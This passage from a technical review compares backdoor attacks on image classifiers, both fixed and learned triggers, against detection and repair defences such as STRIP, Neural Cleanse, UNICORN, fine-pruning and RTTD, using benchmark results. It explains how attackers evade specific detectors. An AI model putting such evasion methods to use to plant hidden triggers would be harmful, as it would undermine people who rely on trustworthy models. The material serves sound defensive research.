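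The default method also puts every triggered image in the same training batch as its clean original, which makes the trigger stand out. An attacker who only supplies data cannot arrange the batches. Shuffling the triggered images into the dataset is closer to what such an attacker could do, and it lowered the success rate of the fixed patch by 13 points and that of IMC by 8. Even with shuffling, IMC needs access to the training run, which the fixed patch does not.

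### Fine-tuning on the same data and moving to new data

A user who downloads a model usually trains it further. After full fine-tuning on the same dataset, IMC's attack success rate was 88.7%, compared with about 30% for each of the other two patches. Retraining only the final classifier hardly affected any of the three. Replacing the classifier with another kind, such as a support vector machine or a random forest, lowered the fixed patch's success rate by at most eight percentage points and IMC's by almost nothing.

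Optimising the trigger beforehand did not protect the backdoor against full fine-tuning. TrojanNN's attack success was 19 points above the fixed patch's before fine-tuning and three points below it afterwards. A backdoor can also last without joint learning. Latent Backdoor kept 95.3% attack success, more than IMC, because it ties the trigger to the model's internal representation of the target class rather than to the model's final prediction.

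Fixed triggers can outperform learned ones when a backdoored model is adapted to a different dataset, reversing the usual order. Pang and colleagues backdoored ImageNet models using opaque 3×3 patches, then adapted the models to CIFAR-10. The fixed patch's attack success rate fell from 90.0% to 77.0%, TrojanNN's from 95.2% to 26.9%, and IMC's from 98.4% to 14.3%, not far above chance. Latent Backdoor's rate after adaptation was 10.0%. Most attacks failed in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

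Pang and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, because a trigger and a model optimised closely for each other on one dataset may depend on details that the next dataset lacks. One pair of datasets cannot establish a general rule, especially as these two also differ in image size. But the simplest attack tested was the most reliable when the model was used on different data, which matters for TrojanZoo's own scenario because people often download pre-trained models for that purpose.

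### Why the direction of a faint trigger matters

A statistical analysis of fixed triggers may explain part of this pattern. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can only poison data, adding the same change $\eta$ to a share $\rho$ of the inputs and giving them the target label. The paper counts the attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model does about as well on both clean and triggered inputs as a model trained on unpoisoned data does on clean ones.

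The main quantity, $h$, measures how far clean data spread in the trigger's direction. It is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the mean of its class, measured along $\eta$, taking whichever class gives the higher value. If the loss is the absolute error in the predicted probability, the average errors on triggered and clean inputs satisfy

$$R_{\text{trig}} \leq \frac{R_{\text{poi}} + C h}{\rho}, \qquad R_{\text{clean}} \leq \frac{R_{\text{poi}} + C h}{1-\rho}$$

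Here $C$ is a constant, and $R_{\text{poi}}$ is the model's error on data with the same mix of clean and triggered inputs as the training set. More training data usually reduces $R_{\text{poi}}$ towards zero but leaves $h$ unchanged. If the trigger points along the line between the two class means, the bounds also require it to be long enough.

$h$ is lower when the trigger is longer or points in a direction in which clean data vary little. Suppose a trigger has length 8 and the clean data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in its direction. The probability that a clean input lies more than 2 from the mean in that direction is 4.6%. In a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same cut-off is four standard deviations from the mean, and the probability is 0.006%. A trigger of length 8 in this second direction moves inputs almost entirely clear of the clean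 data, so the model can learn a separate response to them.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed classes, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction where clean data vary least. They also prove that if clean data have no variation in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds. High-dimensional data such as images often come close to this condition, which would explain how invisible triggers can work.

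The experiments support both parts of the account. In a two-dimensional simulation, error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction in which the data varied least. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch with a pixel value of 15 out of 255 made the model return the target label 87% of the time, and a value of 30 raised this to 99%. WaNet and two other faint triggers changed the low-variance dimensions of the data relatively more than the BadNets patch did.

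This account fits the effect of transparency in TrojanZoo. An opaque patch changes the image so much that the attack succeeds with a change in almost any direction. At 80% transparency, the same patch changes the image one fifth as much, so the direction of the change matters much more, and an optimiser that can choose the patch's colours has an advantage.

It may also explain why scattering the pixels helps. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to brighten and darken together. Suppose a trigger brightens nine pixels equally, each pixel has variance $\sigma^2$ in clean images, and the average correlation between them is $r$. The variance of the clean data in the trigger's direction is then

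$$\sigma^2(1 + 8r)$$

The variance is $8.2\sigma^2$ if the pixels form a block with a correlation of 0.9, and $3.4\sigma^2$ if they are scattered and the correlation drops to 0.3. The standard deviation falls by about a third, so a scattered trigger can be a third shorter than a block and stand out as clearly. These correlations are made up, but the principle applies to any images with smooth areas.

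The theory is also consistent with the failure of learned triggers on new data, because CIFAR-10 images may vary a lot in a direction where ImageNet photographs vary little. However, the theory does not cover fine-tuning or an attacker who controls training. It also assumes that the trigger adds the same change to every input, whereas a patch changes dark and bright pixels by different amounts.

There is little direct evidence that IMC finds better-separated triggers. Pang and colleagues measured how much the neurons that respond most strongly to clean images overlap with those that respond most strongly to triggered images, with 0 meaning complete overlap and 1 meaning none. IMC scored 0.64 and the fixed patch 0.59. An attack that uses reflections as triggers scored 0.65, although its success rate was about 20 points below IMC's.

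### Benchmarks at equal poisoning rates

The first bound, which limits the error for triggered inputs, is divided by $\rho$, so it becomes ten times looser when the poisoning rate drops from 10% to 1%, unless the trigger separates the inputs better. A trigger that works at a high rate may therefore fail at a low one, so a fair comparison needs the same poisoning rate for each trigger.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight image attacks at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The expanded 2024 edition did the same for 12 attacks on four datasets and four model architectures. Both include the input-aware attack alongside fixed patches and blended images.

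Neither edition reports a consistent advantage for learned triggers. In the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, the fixed blended image has the steadiest success rate across datasets at 5% poisoning, and the BadNets patch has the least steady. The patch does worse on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs than on CIFAR-10 but recovers on Tiny ImageNet, where Wu and colleagues made it larger. The choice and size of a fixed trigger can thus change the success rate considerably.

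Trigger size is also a problem for the learned attack. BackdoorBench gives BadNets a nine-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 and sets the input-aware attack's mask density to 0.032, or about 33 of the image's 1,024 pixels. Without a defence, the input-aware attack's success rate varied a lot with mask density. Wu and colleagues also found that its triggers were often highly visible, so any advantage over a small patch could come from the larger change to the image.

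BadNets and the blended-image attack need only poisoned data, while the input-aware attack, LIRA and the original WaNet need control of training, even though WaNet's warp is fixed. When *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) adapted WaNet to work through poisoned data alone, the default warp was too weak for ImageNet. Including WaNet's extra training images, which carry other warps, weakened the attack further.

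Those extra images make even equal poisoning rates misleading. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) uses a rate of 10% for BadNets, WaNet and the input-aware attack. But for each backdoored image, WaNet also uses two "cross" images, which carry mismatched triggers and true labels, and the input-aware attack uses one. The attacker therefore alters about 10% of the images for BadNets, 20% for the input-aware attack and 30% for WaNet.

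Some evaluations use different poisoning rates for different attacks. *BaDExpert* (2023) poisons 0.3% of the training images for a BadNets patch, 5% for WaNet and 20% for BppAttack. The higher rates follow the settings recommended for those attacks, and WaNet needs more poison. On CIFAR-10, *IBD-PSC* (2024) measured a success rate of 3.9% for WaNet at 0.5% poisoning and 28.6% at 1%. Beating WaNet at 1% is therefore weak evidence that a learned trigger is better than fixed triggers in general, because WaNet barely works at that rate and other fixed triggers work well with less poison.

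The choice of which images to poison can affect the success rate more than learning the trigger does. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, LIRA's success rate was less than two points higher than WaNet's, but it fell by 3.3 points on one network and 4.7 on another when the images were chosen by the paper's confidence-based method instead of at random. Wu and colleagues also found that selection made a clear difference at 1% poisoning but little at 10%.

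The victim's architecture may also change the ranking. In TrojanZoo, most attacks did worst on a VGG network, and IMC was among the few that the architecture barely affected. In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, the BadNets patch did especially well on a VGG network, while WaNet and two other attacks whose triggers vary between images generally did worse there. The VGG networks and triggers in the two studies were not identical.

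*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) gives every attack the same access by delivering it through poisoned data alone. For the input-aware attack, this meant training a generator for each dataset and using it to make the poisoned images. On traffic signs without a defence, every attack had a success rate above 99%, whether the trigger was a 2×2 patch, a warp or the output of a generator. The rates therefore differ by at most one point, which is too little to show whether learning the trigger helps. Fainter triggers or lower poisoning rates, still with access to data alone, could reveal a difference.

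## Detecting and removing learned triggers

Most of these attacks succeed almost every time when there is no defence, so learned and fixed triggers differ more when someone tests the model or its inputs. ONION and human readers can catch odd wording in text, but human inspectors could not tell LIRA's images from clean ones. Most other tests measure how the model responds to an input or examine the model directly, and each assumes something about how backdoors behave. A learned trigger can violate that assumption, but sometimes it fits the assumption better than a fixed trigger does.

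### Mixing an input with other images

STRIP checks inputs as they arrive. It blends each one with several clean images and records the model's predictions for the blends. A photograph of a frog blended with one of a truck should confuse the model. If a trigger controls the prediction, the model stays confident in the target label whatever the other image shows. STRIP measures the confusion by the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_k$:

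$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If the model gives 50% each to "frog" and "truck", the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives 98% to "bird" and 2% to one other label, the entropy is 0.14 bits, and STRIP treats such a low value as a sign of a trigger.

In TrojanZoo, Pang and colleagues tested STRIP on opaque patches, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. STRIP caught 99% of the inputs with IMC's jointly optimised patch but only 7% of those with the fixed patch, barely above its false-alarm rate. It caught 13% of the inputs with the patch from TrojanNN, which optimises the patch beforehand.

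STRIP blends an input half and half with another image, which makes an opaque patch half transparent. A model that learned an opaque fixed patch apparently responds little to the weakened patch, while IMC's patch still dominates the blend. STRIP therefore works on strong, universal triggers that override the rest of the image, which joint optimisation tends to produce. Latent Backdoor, the other attack that reached 100% success with a mostly transparent patch on CIFAR-10, was also easy to catch, at 91%.

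An attacker who expects STRIP can train the model to evade it. Pang and colleagues retrained IMC's model on images that carried a very transparent copy of the trigger and kept their true labels, so the model learned to ignore such copies. With a 6×6 patch, this cut STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 points. However, the attacker can then no longer use a very transparent trigger.

NEO, another input filter, covers parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes. It caught 29% of inputs with either the fixed patch or IMC's. NEO assumes that the trigger sits in one small spot, as both patches do.

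### Triggers tied to one image

Input-specific triggers can evade STRIP without any special adjustment. Nguyen and Tran reported that their input-aware attack passed the test, and Doan and colleagues reported the same for LIRA.

The input-aware attack's cross-trigger training explains its result against STRIP. When STRIP blends a triggered frog image with a cat image, the trigger no longer matches the picture, so the model no longer reliably predicts the target label. The prediction entropy is then similar to that of a blend of images without triggers.

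LIRA has no cross-trigger training, so it must pass for a different reason, probably because its trigger does not survive blending. Blending halves the trigger noise, which changed each pixel value by at most 1.3 brightness levels, and adds a photograph that changes most values by far more.

A universal trigger keeps working when the image around it changes, so the attacker can reuse it on other images, but this also makes it vulnerable to detection by STRIP. An input-specific trigger stops working when the image changes, so the attacker has to run the inserter on every new image.

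### Comparing internal representations

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples in a training set. Both run the examples through the trained model and record the output of a late hidden layer, which gives each example a vector $h(x)$. Activation clustering sorts the vectors for each label into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspect. The spectral method finds the direction $v$ in which the vectors for one label vary most and scores each example by

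$$s(x) = \big((h(x) - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector for that label. Suppose that the examples labelled "bird" consist of 5,000 birds and 500 triggered frogs. The model recognises the birds by their shape and the frogs by the trigger, so the frogs' vectors tend to lie off to one side and get high scores.

Learning the trigger does not by itself remove this separation. IMC's triggers activated slightly more distinct neurons than the fixed patch did. But an attacker who controls training can add a penalty on the separation to the joint objective, as the Wasserstein backdoor does. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, describe its inserter as a U-Net or autoencoder that learns to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the victim model's internal representations of clean and triggered data.

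The Wasserstein distance between two sets of points is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to form the other. On a line, for example, the points 1, 2 and 3 must move an average of 3 to become 4, 5 and 6. Lowering the distance pulls the triggered examples towards the clean ones, so that they don't form a separate group. It cannot make the vector of a triggered frog image identical to that of the clean image, because the rest of the network must still give the two different labels.

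Attacks that insert triggers by a fixed rule can also evade detection. Jia and colleagues describe Adaptive Blend, which leaves the correct label on some triggered images and hides random parts of the trigger during training. This blurs the boundary between clean and poisoned examples.

The defender's lack of access to the training data is a bigger obstacle than the attacker's penalty on separation. Both tests need the dataset that the attacker used, but an attacker who delivers a finished model can supply a clean dataset with it. The defender would then find nothing, even if the model clearly separated triggered examples from clean ones. TrojanZoo instead applies activation clustering to inputs that arrive after deployment, where the penalty could still help the attacker.

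Tang and colleagues argue more generally that a backdoor is easier to detect when the task the backdoored model performs differs more from the ordinary task. They measure the difference between the two tasks' distributions of inputs and labels, $\mathcal{D}_P$ for the ordinary task and $\mathcal{D}_B$ for the backdoored one, by

$$d = \sup_h \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_P}[h(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_B}[h(x,y)] \Big)$$

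where $h$ can be any function that gives each example a score from 0 to 1. If triggered inputs practically never occur in ordinary data and make up 8% of the backdoored task, the distance is 0.08. The share of examples that any test flags can then differ between the two tasks by at most eight points.

An attacker can shorten the distance by poisoning less, by making triggered inputs resemble ordinary ones, or by making the model's outputs on them less extreme. Tang and colleagues found that existing stealthy attacks shortened it only slightly, because none brought both the inputs and the outputs closer to ordinary ones. A faint learned trigger brings only the inputs closer. In their tests on four datasets, attacks with a shorter distance were harder to detect.

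### Searching a model for its trigger

A user who receives a finished model can search it for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of trigger inversion, takes each label $y$ in turn and looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(\theta; (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,\; y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term favours a pattern that makes the model classify many images as $y$, and the second favours a small mask. For most labels, the pattern has to cover a good part of the image, but for a label with a backdoor, a few pixels may be enough.

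Neural Cleanse then checks whether one label's mask is unusually small. It computes an anomaly index by dividing the mask's distance from the median size by the typical deviation from that median, and treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. If the median mask covers 40 pixels, the typical deviation is 8, and one label's mask covers 15, that label's index is $25/8 \approx 3.1$.

Pang and colleagues report these average indices for the target label:

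| Test | Fixed patch | Optimised beforehand (TrojanNN) | Optimised jointly (IMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3.08 | 2.69 | 1.66 |
| TABOR | 3.26 | 2.49 | 1.89 |
| ABS | 3.02 | 4.16 | 3.15 |
| NeuronInspect | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| DeepInspect | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

TABOR extends the search by penalizing large or scattered patterns. NeuronInspect compares heatmaps of the pixels that matter for each label, and DeepInspect uses a generative network to propose triggers. Neither NeuronInspect nor DeepInspect detected even the fixed patch.

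IMC stays below the detection threshold on Neural Cleanse and TABOR. Pang and colleagues attribute this to joint optimisation, which changes the model less. The true triggers covered nine pixels. For the fixed patch, Neural Cleanse found a working trigger with a mask size of about 5, so the model responded to a much smaller trigger than the one it was trained on. For IMC, the recovered mask had a size of 8.6. This may help IMC avoid detection, because a larger mask is closer in size to the masks that ordinary labels need and so stands out less.

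The recovered trigger also matched the real one less closely for IMC than for the fixed patch. Of the pixels in either the recovered or the real mask, 13% were in both for IMC, compared with 55% for the fixed patch. A defender who uses the recovered pattern to repair the model may therefore be working with the wrong trigger.

ABS flagged all three attacks because it assumes that a backdoor leaves a neuron that raises a single label's score on many different images. It stimulates individual neurons to find one that does this, then searches for an input pattern that activates it. Joint training can leave such a neuron behind even when it makes the trigger harder to find starting from the input. But Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to ABS by adding the test's loss to the training loss, and the adapted version evaded ABS much better. An attacker can add any test to the joint objective if they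 can write it as a differentiable loss.

A fixed trigger can also evade Neural Cleanse. Jia and colleagues backdoored models with a fixed patch, using a lower learning rate for the poisoned examples. At a hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse missed about half of the models. This attacker also controlled training, so that control accounts for some of the evasion that one might otherwise credit to a learned inserter.

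### Inversion for triggers that are not patches

A warp or a separate noise pattern for every image has no single mask and pattern to recover. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, deal with this by searching for a transformation of the image as well. With $\psi$ for the transformation and $\psi^{-1}$ for its inverse, they assume that the trigger has the form

$$g(x) = \psi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot \psi(x) + m\odot p\big)$$

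For an ordinary patch, $\psi$ leaves the image unchanged. For other triggers, it maps the image to a space where the trigger becomes a fixed pattern. UNICORN models $\psi$ and its inverse with two U-Nets and optimises them together with the mask and pattern. The defender's search thus resembles the attacker's joint training, except that the suspect model stays fixed.

Two flexible networks could easily find a change that makes any model misclassify images, so Wang and colleagues add constraints. The changed image must look like the original, and the mask may cover only about a tenth of the transformed space. The trigger must also act through a small part of the model's internal features, and those features must produce the target label even when the rest come from a different image. Without this last condition, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94.25% to 64.56%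 on one network.

With ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 model, the recovered triggers had these success rates, in percent:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40 | 99.61 |
| Blended image | 90.75 | 99.74 |
| WaNet | 61.90 | 99.95 |
| BppAttack | 55.83 | 99.33 |

UNICORN averaged 95.60% across all attacks, networks and datasets, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* repeats this figure. It measures whether the recovered trigger works, which is easier than telling backdoored models from clean ones. All eight attacks in the main tests use fixed rules, so the results show that UNICORN can handle triggers that are not patches, but not whether it can handle learned inserters.

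BTI-DBF first splits a model's internal features into those the model needs for its ordinary task and the rest. It then trains a generator to change an image so that the first group stays nearly the same and the second changes a great deal. The defender can then use the generated triggers to retrain the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this repair on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. It cut the input-aware attack's success rate from 97.10% to 1.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.88% to 89.54%.

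The same procedure left the fixed blended image at 100%. *REFINE* (2025) also found that BTI-DBF recovers a BadNets patch well but, for the blended image, produces something quite unlike the real trigger. This method therefore removed an image-specific learned trigger more easily than one of the oldest fixed triggers.

*BAN* (2024) identifies a flaw in how BTI-DBF separates ordinary features from backdoor features. BTI-DBF selects the ordinary features with a mask of unlimited size, so the search can lower its loss by selecting every feature, which leaves none in which to look for the backdoor. *BAN* fixes this by adding a constraint on the mask.

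LIRA is not among the eight attacks UNICORN was tested on or the twelve that Xu, Liu and colleagues tested. The success against the input-aware attack may not extend to LIRA, because LIRA's noise is less than a twentieth as large. However, inversion easily detected the input-aware attack when it was trained without cross-trigger training, which LIRA also lacks.

A gradient search can work by coming close to the trigger without matching it exactly. This is enough because a backdoored model's output often changes little around triggered inputs, according to research called GRASP that the TrojAI report describes. An attacker could make the model respond to a narrower range of triggers, but those triggers would probably be more vulnerable to compression and other small changes.

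### Pruning and retraining

A defender can also try to repair a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then briefly trains the rest of the network on clean data. Adversarial retraining searches for small changes to clean images that raise the model's loss, then trains the model to label the changed images correctly.

Pang and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10:

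| | Fixed patch | Optimised beforehand (TrojanNN) | Optimised jointly (IMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before repair (%) | 93.3 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Fall in ASR after fine-pruning (points) | 82.9 | 86.5 | 26.9 |
| Fall in ASR after adversarial retraining (points) | 83.2 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| Clean accuracy lost to fine-pruning (points) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Clean accuracy lost to adversarial retraining (points) | 11.1 | 10.4 | 11.4 |

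Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that do little on clean images. It left IMC with a success rate of about 73% and the other two attacks with 10% to 13%. Pang and colleagues suggest that IMC survives because it optimises the trigger with respect to all the neurons, while TrojanNN targets only a few, but elsewhere in the paper they describe IMC's triggers as embedded in a few neurons. Their measure of how far clean and triggered images activate different neurons fits the pattern of survival better than either explanation. After fine-pruning, it fell from 0.59 to 0.20 for the fixed patch, but only from 0.64 to 0.38 for IMC.

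Adversarial retraining makes a weaker assumption, that a limited change to the input flips the prediction. Every trigger in the table has this property, so optimising the trigger did not protect the backdoor. However, retraining lowered clean accuracy by 11 points, which is too much for many uses. An attacker can also prepare for it by using adversarial training while inserting the backdoor, which leaves the user's retraining little to correct. Pang and colleagues found that IMC kept much more of its success when the attacker did this.

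Changing the input instead of the model did little in the same tests. Averaging predictions over noisy copies of an image lowered attack success by half a point for the fixed patch and not at all for IMC. Shrinking the image and then enlarging it lowered success by 2.2 points for the fixed patch and 0.2 for IMC. Passing the image through an autoencoder, which rebuilds it from a compressed summary, lowered success by 6 points for the fixed patch and 16 for IMC, but it also reduced clean accuracy by at least 11 points.

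### Traces in the weights

IMC might suggest that learned triggers resist repair in general. Xu, Liu and colleagues found the opposite for the input-aware attack. On CIFAR-10, with 5% poisoning and a ResNet18 model, they report these success rates, in percent:

| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware | Narcissus | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 98.0 |
| Fine-pruning | 71.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 96.5 | 99.7 |
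| ANP | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| CLP | 49.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 97.8 | 87.9 |
| FT-SAM | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 80.1 |
| Unlearning with BTI-DBF | 13.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 98.1 | 99.0 |

ANP perturbs the weights to find neurons that activate the backdoor. CLP removes channels that are too sensitive to small changes in their input, and it calculates this sensitivity from the weights without any data. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model to shrink unusually large weights.

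The fixed patch survived fine-pruning far better here than in TrojanZoo, at 71.7% instead of about 10%, so a single result for this defence is weak evidence about a type of trigger. The input-aware attack was more consistently weak, since all five repairs left it at 3% or less.

To find out why, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron responds to the trigger. For neuron $k$ with output $f_k$, they average the change over a set $D$ of clean images:

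$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} \big\lVert f_k(x) - f_k(g(x)) \big\rVert$$

In the backdoored models, some neurons changed far more than any in a clean model. Pruning or shrinking a few of these neurons can remove the backdoor, but a defender cannot calculate the changes without the inserter $g$.

Xu, Liu and colleagues conjecture that triggers which barely alter the pixels need stronger internal features to succeed. This fits WaNet, but it fits the input-aware attack less well because that attack's triggers are large and often visible. Another possible reason is that the model has to detect whether the trigger matches the image, and a small change to the weights may disrupt this.

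Most repair methods failed to remove the Narcissus backdoor, although its trigger is also learned. The trigger noise already pushes images towards the target class, so the backdoored model has less to learn and its weights show fewer signs of the backdoor. Some of this noise may also act as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which would still work after the backdoor was removed.

Grond, proposed by Xu, Liu and colleagues, uses similar noise and also applies a defence during training. After each pass through the data, it replaces the weights of the most sensitive neurons with the layer's average, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Grond kept a success rate of at least 80% in the table. Like the adapted versions of IMC, it requires the attacker to control the training run.

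How well a repair works can also depend on the dataset. CLP almost eliminated the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, but on a 200-class subset of ImageNet it left the attack with a success rate of 84.5%. With FT-SAM, the success rate on that subset was 0.7%.

### Repeating outsourced training

All these tests look for a feature that known backdoors share. Jia and colleagues instead check whether a hired server trained the model as instructed. Their method, RTTD, splits the training run into short stretches. For some stretches, the client gives the same starting weights, data and instructions to several other servers and compares the models they return.

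Honest servers return slightly different models because the order of the data varies and their hardware differs in small ways. A server that adds a backdoor also trains its model on a second task, so its model should differ more. RTTD measures the distance between every pair of models and looks for the tight cluster of small distances that honest pairs should form. A statistical test then checks whether the main server's distances fit that cluster.

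The distance between models must reflect the models' behavior. Jia and colleagues recommend Zest, which hides random parts of some reference images, records each model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them. Comparing the weights directly is less safe because a malicious server can use a low learning rate to keep them close to their starting values.

The main experiments used eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each malicious server with a different attack or variant. The attacks included three fixed patches, WaNet and two versions of the Wasserstein backdoor. Over 15 runs, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. The one error was a false alarm about an honest server, so RTTD detected every malicious server, including those with learned inserters. It also classified all five servers correctly in a small test with a text classifier.

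Adaptive attackers trained a clean model themselves, then trained the backdoored model to imitate it on partly hidden images. This reduced the distance, but they could not bring it into the range of clean models, even when they knew the exact reference images.

RTTD's statistical test needs about six honest servers to exceed 95% accuracy, and the method assumes that malicious servers do not cooperate or share a backdoor. The test also failed when the learning rate was ten times higher, because the honest models differed too much from each other.

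A client that checks $m$ stretches of $k$ steps on $n$ servers adds $m k (n-1)$ steps of repeated training. Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. Checking five of them on eight servers adds 70,000 steps, or 78% of the original run. If an attacker could insert a backdoor in a single step, the chance of checking the right stretch would be $5/45$, or 11%. Jia and colleagues consider this a worst case, because later training tends to erase a backdoor that the attacker does not reinforce.

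RTTD cannot find a backdoor that comes from the client's own data or starting weights, since every honest server would reproduce it. It is therefore useful against attacks such as LIRA if the attacker is the hired trainer, but not against COMBAT or Sleeper Agent, whose attackers release a dataset.

### Other triggers after a repair

Most of these repair tests count a backdoor as gone when the original trigger stops working. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, questions this measure. It starts from the average shift that a trigger causes in the model's internal features:

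$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average feature vectors of triggered and clean images. A search then looks for a small change to each image that produces the target label and moves the features in the direction $d$.

After repair on CIFAR-10, the original and alternative triggers had these success rates, in percent:

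| Attack | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blended image | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to match the internal attention of a clean model. Either method would appear to work, or nearly work, to a defender who tested only the original trigger.

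However, some of the alternative triggers may not use the backdoor. The search uses the model's gradients to compute a separate change for each image, and the same method can produce adversarial examples for a clean model. The paper does not report how often such a targeted search succeeds on clean models, so it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor. Movement in the direction $d$ is weak evidence that a trigger uses the backdoor, because $d$ strongly raises the target label's score and almost any change that produces the label could move in that direction.

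One result suggests that the type of backdoor matters. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary targeted search limited to 8 brightness steps reached the target label for 97% to 99% of images with BadNets, the blended image and WaNet, but for only 22% with the input-aware attack. The rates would probably be more similar if the search relied only on weaknesses that every classifier has. The input-aware model may respond to a narrower range of patterns, although its different training could also have made it generally harder to fool.

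Retraining on correctly labelled inputs that contain the exact trigger was less reliable against the input-aware attack than against the others, probably because a sample of its triggers does not cover the rest. A defender therefore needs to test a repaired model with newly optimised triggers and run the same search on a comparable clean model, because only the difference between the two results measures what remains of the backdoor.

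### Which tests each defender can run

The choice of tests depends first on what the defender can see:

| Defender's access | Available tests | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and predictions only | STRIP, Scale-up | Clean images and predicted probabilities for STRIP |
| The finished model | Neural Cleanse, ABS, UNICORN, BTI-DBF, pruning, retraining | Usually a small clean dataset; none for CLP |
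| The training data and control of training | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, confusion training | The full dataset, including the poisoned part |
| Several hired training servers | RTTD | Enough honest servers that do not collude with the malicious ones |

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested defences including Scale-up, which multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Scale-up needs neither the model's weights nor clean images, so a customer of an online service can use it.

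Someone who downloads a model usually needs some clean data to detect or remove a trigger. In the tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, fine-pruning and BTI-DBF used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, and most of the other defenses used 1%. Neural Cleanse is a poor choice against the input-aware attack and LIRA because it assumes that all triggered inputs share the same patch. BTI-DBF and UNICORN make fewer assumptions about the trigger's form, and FT-SAM does not need to recover the trigger.

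Computing time rarely prevents the use of these defenses. On one graphics card, Pang and colleagues needed about half an hour per model for Neural Cleanse or ABS, 35 minutes for fine-pruning and nearly five hours for adversarial retraining. STRIP took 0.18 seconds per input.

A defender who trains on a downloaded dataset has the most options. Confusion training, for example, adds batches of clean images with random labels. These disrupt what the model has learned about ordinary objects but leave the link between trigger and target label intact, so any example whose dataset label the model still predicts is suspect. This should work against COMBAT, whose poisoned images carry the trigger, but it may miss Sleeper Agent, whose poisoned images do not contain the patch. The defender can still use the tests for finished models against Sleeper Agent, because its patch is a fixed trigger of the kind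 Neural Cleanse assumes.
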